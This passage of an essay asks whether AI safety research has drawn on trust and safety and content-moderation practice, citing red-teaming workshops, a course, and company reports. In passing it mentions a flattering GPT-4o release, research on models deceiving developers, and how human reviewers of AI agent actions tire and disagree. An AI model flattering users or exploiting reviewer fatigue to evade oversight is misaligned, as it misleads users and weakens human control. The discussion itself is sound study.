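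Other people have moved between the fields. Lama Ahmad studied the effects of social media on elections at Facebook before leading red-teaming work at OpenAI. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop she helped organize with the founder of Microsoft's AI red team and Sarah Roberts, a leading scholar of moderators' work. The organizers planned to draw on what researchers already knew about moderation and its effects on workers.

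Even Vykhrest, who thinks the two communities mostly hold separate conversations, says Anthropic and OpenAI have put experts from other fields on their internal safety teams.

Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard spent a week on content policy in 2025. The students read Masnick's guide and Newton's report on moderators, and heard from a member of OpenAI's policy staff. They also tried to write rules for generated images, and found loopholes in every rule. One week in one course doesn't show what most AI safety students learn, but some now study these problems before they start work.

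The evidence best supports the view that large AI companies absorbed much of this knowledge while published research did not. OpenAI's reports on scam networks and its estimates of how many users show signs of crisis use familiar trust and safety methods, but they appeared on the company's website rather than at a conference. Roytburg and Miller left company reports out of their data, so they would have missed such work even with a trust and safety category.

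Managers may not act on what their employees know. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving?*, many of the achievements of trust and safety depended on public pressure and the threat of regulation. If that is right, hiring more trust and safety veterans will do little at a company that faces neither.

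### Whether researchers should have done more

AI safety researchers have a good reply to the charge that they neglect trust and safety practice. There are few of them, and while companies can hire people who already know how to run an appeals process, nobody yet knows how to make a much more intelligent machine safe. Vykhrest accepts that alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and autonomous systems raise new technical problems. The usual trust and safety method of learning from failures is also a poor guide to catastrophic harm.

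Trust and safety also hasn't solved its own problems, so a researcher could reasonably ask what there is to copy. Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* argues that AI developers needn't start from nothing, but it also says moderation is "still awful." Ravi Iyer doubts that most trust and safety workers would recommend simply hiring more of them. Willner thinks people are bad at applying rules consistently.

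This reply works well for research on whether a model might deceive its developers, but much less well for research on misuse, where platforms' experience changes what researchers should measure. For example, a jailbreak test that ignores account bans may favor the wrong defenses.

AI safety researchers can also learn from content moderation's failures. Those who plan to show human reviewers every suspicious action by an AI agent could learn from moderators how quickly reviewers tire, how often they disagree and what happens when managers reward speed. The researchers would still have to find out whether agents differ from users in ways that matter, but they could avoid designing a review system that has already failed in a moderation center.

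Columbia Journalism Review recommends that people who work on AI talk to those who have done trust and safety work. For a researcher who studies misuse, a few such conversations would take far less work than an experiment. But nondisclosure agreements may keep former trust and safety workers from giving the most useful answers, especially about which safeguards a company tried and abandoned.
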